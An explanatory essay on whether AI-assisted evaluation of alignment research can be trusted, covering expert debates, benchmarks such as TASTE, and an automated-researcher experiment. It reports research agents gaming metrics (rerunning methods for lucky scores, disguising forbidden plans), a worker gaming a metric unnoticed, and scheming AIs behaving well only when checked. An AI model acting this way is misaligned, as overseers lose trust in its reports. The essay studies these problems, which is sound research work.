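Leike and Paul Christiano hold that evaluating alignment research is easier than producing it. In an online discussion in 2022, Leike argued that if this were false, the field would be in trouble even without AI, because anyone who found a good proposal would struggle to convince others to use it. Others in the discussion thought AI research differed in an important way. Human researchers make honest mistakes but rarely try to make a bad proposal look good, whereas training an AI to win reviewers' approval could teach it to do so.

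Leike distinguished two versions of the claim. The strong version is that people can avoid accepting bad proposals without help. Rejecting some good ones is acceptable, because an AI can easily write more. Leike thought this version was probably false, though it might hold for the first AI systems able to do useful alignment research. He was fairly optimistic about the weaker version, that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at producing them.

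John Wentworth answered with a counting argument. Of all possible ten-page documents, some would convince a reviewer that they contained a good alignment proposal. Only a tiny fraction of those would be correct, because correctness is an additional, demanding requirement. Another participant illustrated this with made-up numbers. If 2²⁰⁰ documents are persuasive and 2¹⁰⁰ of them are correct, a randomly chosen persuasive document has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of being correct.

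Christiano objected that the same count applies to documents written by people. Wentworth replied that human authors know how they reached their conclusions, so they can trust the process as well as the result. Christiano also thought the argument was too broad, since it would make evaluation hopeless for any imperfect evaluator. Wentworth agreed that this was a central point of disagreement.

The count describes a generator that picks at random from everything persuasive, which no real generator does. Wentworth's worry therefore depends on how strongly training has selected for persuasion.

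Evaluation time matters too. Christiano thought that fooling people is clearly easier than doing good work when they evaluate the work briefly, but he expected good work to become easier when they take a long time and hear from well-informed critics.

Learning to evaluate work can take more effort than producing it. Wei Dai, another participant, gave the example of AES, a widely used encryption method. Dai guessed that designing AES took perhaps a tenth of the effort people had spent learning to recognise a good cipher, including discovering the attacks a cipher must withstand. Nobody can yet prove that AES is secure. Christiano still thought that recognising a good cipher was easier than inventing one.

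### A refrigerator with a hidden fault

When the dispute resumed in 2024, Wentworth argued that if people could easily tell good household products from bad ones, they would not be surrounded by products that could easily be better. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that he and Christiano hold that verification is easier than generation, not that it is easy. A buyer may miss a refrigerator's faults, but Shah saw little reason to care unless the buyer could more easily make a better one from scratch.

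Suppose a refrigerator's display shows 4 °C when the food inside is at 9 °C. A buyer can find the fault by leaving a cheap thermometer inside overnight, which is far easier than building a refrigerator. Now suppose a joint in the cooling pipe will crack in three years. Few buyers would know to check the joint, and the thermometer would give a normal reading. Shah's claim still holds, since a refrigerator built at home would probably be worse. Wentworth is also right, because the buyer checked the refrigerator and missed the fault.

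Buyers can live with such faults because repair shops learn which models break, manufacturers give guarantees, and a failure usually does no more harm than spoiling some food. A safety technique for an AI more capable than any before it has no track record, and people may be unable to undo its first failure. Wentworth argues that delegation is blocked if survival depends on even one property that people can't verify. One candidate he gives is whether a system is strategically deceiving its developers. Mark Xu, who rejected Wentworth's account of the disagreement, replied that such deception takes many forms, that developers can detect some of them, and that they can use what they learn from simple forms to look for more complicated ones.

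Shah also argued that delegating alignment research to AIs makes sense even if their work is hard to verify. Suppose people have AIs twice as smart as themselves and must align the next ones, which will be four times as smart. If the first AIs are not aligned, research by people alone is unlikely to help much. If they are aligned, using them improves the odds of aligning the next ones.

As Shah says, this argument takes the pace of AI progress as given. If developers could stop building more capable systems until people understood them better, the difficulty of verification would be a reason to stop. Knowing whether evaluation is easier than generation helps to decide who should do the research, but developers also need to know whether evaluation is easy enough for them to rely on the results and build the next system.

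### Carlsmith's division of alignment research

Some alignment research is much easier to evaluate than the rest. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) divides the field into work scored by a number, ordinary empirical work and conceptual work.

| Kind of work | Example | How people can evaluate it |
|---|---|---|
| Scored by a number ("number-go-up") | Making a model refuse more harmful requests | Run a test and compare the scores |
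| Ordinary empirical work | Finding out why a model deceives its users | Examine the experiment, repeat it and test its predictions |
| Conceptual work | Arguing that a safety technique will still work on far more capable AI | Judge the argument, often with no experiment that could settle it |

An evaluator who is less capable than an untrusted AI in every way can still judge its work by a numerical score, provided the AI can't tamper with the test. But frmsaul (2026) notes in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* that human researchers must still decide which metrics are worth improving, and that some problems are hard to express as a metric at all.

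Carlsmith also distinguishes evaluating an AI's output from evaluating the process that produced it. A reviewer can evaluate the output by looking for mistakes in an AI's paper, or the process by studying how training shaped the AI's behaviour or looking inside the model for signs of dishonesty. If the AI is honest wherever people can check it, they have some reason to trust it elsewhere. That inference is much weaker if the AI may be scheming, because a schemer has a reason to behave well only where people can check.

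Carlsmith proposes using AI for empirical research first and directing much of that research at improving both kinds of evaluation. For instance, AI agents could test how often reviewers notice errors in a paper and which tools help them notice more. People could then use the improved methods on conceptual work.

### Ten failures that benchmarks can measure

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reported a large experiment on work scored by a number. AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. These included deception, *sycophancy* (agreeing with users who are wrong) and compliance with *jailbreaks*, which are harmful requests worded to get round a model's safeguards. For each failure, the experiment ran as follows:

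1. Five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results.
2. Before testing a method, an agent wrote a short paper describing it. The agent could not revise the paper afterwards to fit the result.
3. Another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 read the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied a stronger model's answers.
4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate evaluator scored it on three to five benchmarks. The agent never saw the test questions.
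5. The researchers tested leading methods on a further benchmark that the agents had never been told about.

The evaluator scored a method on each benchmark by the share of the gap it closed between the original model's result and a perfect one. It then combined these shares with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. A method that closed 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another would score 30% overall, the square root of 0.9 × 0.1, rather than the ordinary average of 50%. A method that made no progress on one benchmark would score zero overall.

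The agents improved the scores for all ten failures. For each failure, the top method also beat the original model on the hidden benchmark. The method chosen for further testing on each failure also worked on a larger model, up to 4.7 times the size. The researchers then used Petri, an automated audit in which one AI model invents situations that might tempt another to misbehave. The trained models did better than the originals in nearly every comparison.

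For a human baseline, 28 researchers contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. Each researcher had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures, and had up to eight hours to develop a method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the human researchers closed 20%.

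The comparison is biased in the agents' favour, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents could see their scores and try again, while the human researchers could not. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 methods per failure, which inflates it. If random variation typically moved a score by 3 points, the best of 150 equally good methods would look nearly 8 points better than it was. This makes the agents' margin over the human ideas less certain, but it cannot explain the gains on the hidden benchmark.

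In a second, fairer comparison, Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from the human ideas and 30 from directions that the agents chose themselves. The two groups reached similar scores, so the agents did not seem to need human guidance on these tasks.

The evaluator and the hidden questions provided the outside check, and neither had to match the agents' research ability. The agents may also have harmed abilities that the evaluator measured poorly. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The evaluator still accepted these methods because its samples were too small to reliably distinguish such drops from chance. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

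Some agents cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, and in 26 of those cases an agent had rerun the same method hoping to get a better score by chance. Others copied a benchmark's format or tried to disguise a forbidden plan. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. These agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, though, and people can miss such behaviour. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes a run in which a researcher who knew the task well did not notice that an AI worker had spent some of its time gaming the metric.

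Chen and colleagues also had a weaker model align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. The two models scored 156 and 158 on an index of general capability, so the gap between them was small. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the early version's score on the Petri audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. Conceptual research lacks the kind of audit score that was available throughout this experiment.

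### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on judging whether a project is worth starting, a task with no such score. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety experiments, and experienced researchers scored them. Other models then saw two proposals at a time and predicted which one a researcher had preferred.

The final test had 92 pairs. Claude Fable 5 did best, matching the researchers' preferences on 60% of them, while Baig and colleagues put human performance at 77%. The weakest of the 19 models scored about 41%. Random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60% on a test this short, so even Fable 5 was barely distinguishable from chance. If all 19 models' choices were unrelated to the researchers' preferences, the best score would still reach 60% about half the time.

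Other results suggest that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason. It was also right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions, so it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18, where both answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on these pairs by 17 percentage points.

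In November, Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*). Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. These models are much better than their predecessors at mathematics and programming, but that progress has evidently not carried over to predicting these researchers' preferences. Whether this makes the models bad judges of research depends on how good the researchers' own judgments were.

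### What the expert labels rest on

Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety supplied the labels. Each label records one researcher's preference between two proposals. A preference became a label only if the researcher scored the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale and reported strong confidence in both scores after discussing them with a colleague.

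Before these discussions, researchers agreed with one another on only 53% of comparisons, little better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% among confident judgments made after discussion, and the other filters raised it to 77%. The 77% therefore describes agreement on unusually clear cases. It is also an indirect estimate, because often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both.

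A simple calculation shows what such figures could mean. Suppose that every pair has a right answer, that each researcher finds it with probability p, and that their errors are independent. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 77% then implies that each researcher is right about 87% of the time, and agreement of 53% implies only 62%. If the labels are right 87% of the time, a perfect judge of research would match them on only 87% of pairs, and the test would count its correct judgments on the rest as errors. If the researchers share a mistaken belief, their agreement is even weaker evidence that they are right.

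The researchers also had only ten minutes per proposal, with 90 minutes to read and score all 15 and another hour to discuss them. A commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither side had given a considered opinion, since the researchers had so little time and Fable 5 had used little computation and had no web search. Christiano expected that in short evaluations like this, fooling people would be easier than doing good work.

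Nobody ran the proposed experiments to see which were worthwhile. A TASTE score instead measures agreement with a small group of researchers. Their preferences are an outside standard because the models did not produce them, but it is unknown how well those preferences predict good research.

### Judging research by its results

Models do much better when experimental results settle the question. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models and 24 human experts the same open-ended AI research problems. Each model chose which experiments to run, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model drew conclusions from the results. The benchmark compares how much compute models and human experts need to reach the same score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts, with a plausible range from 1.15 to 4.37.

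TasteVal gives the researcher a fixed problem, whereas TASTE also requires an opinion on which problems matter. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found the same division in political science, where the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published but mostly failed to pick better questions.

Results are also an imperfect standard if they measure the wrong thing. *TastyBench* asked models to predict how quickly papers would gather citations. The models did badly, but the researchers suspected citations were a flawed measure of a project's value. Developers may learn whether a safety technique works only when they apply it to a dangerous system, which is too late to help them decide whether to use it.

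Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research organisation. Human graders found that no model met the standard expected of Epoch's employees on any task. The models also preferred their own output to better human work. A model with this bias would be a poor judge of whether an AI-written safety analysis should replace a human one.

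### The cost of human checking

If models can't yet be trusted to judge research, people have to do it, and their time is limited. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of doing tasks with AI is falling fast, but the cost of checking the results can fall only so far because checking takes human time. A growing amount of AI work is therefore too expensive to check, and companies may find it profitable to use that work anyway. The paper also warns that experts may become scarcer, because people learn to judge work by doing the junior tasks that AI is taking over.

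In Chen and colleagues' experiment, an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the training of the small models, while a human researcher cost $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960 and produced about 150 methods. If a researcher needed an hour to check each method, checking them all would cost $22,500, more than 20 times as much as running the agents.

In that experiment, the benchmarks ranked the methods, so people could concentrate on the few at the top instead of checking them all. Conceptual work has no such ranking, and spot checks help little when a safety case depends on every step being right.

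Leike's reply is to use AI to help with the evaluation. An assistant can point to a suspected flaw and leave a person to confirm it, so nobody has to trust the assistant's verdict. Debate is based on the same idea. If this cut an hour's review to six minutes, the same researchers could check ten times as much. They would still fall behind if AI output grew a hundredfold, unless the assistance improved as well.

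The recorded discussions behind TASTE suggest where an AI assistant would help most. In 17% of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one did not know of relevant earlier work. An AI could quote the misread passage or find the earlier paper, and the researcher could confirm either in a minute. Another 23% came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise. Experiments could settle some of these, and AI agents can run experiments cheaply. A further 21% concerned how to weigh a project's importance, novelty and chance of success, which quotations and experiments can't settle directly.

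Developers could measure such help by planting known flaws in research papers and counting how many of the flaws reviewers find with and without an assistant. They could also count how often reviewers reject sound papers, to check whether the assistant merely makes reviewers more suspicious. This would make part of the evaluation problem measurable. However, the test can include only flaws that someone knew how to plant, and Wentworth is concerned about flaws that nobody knows to look for.
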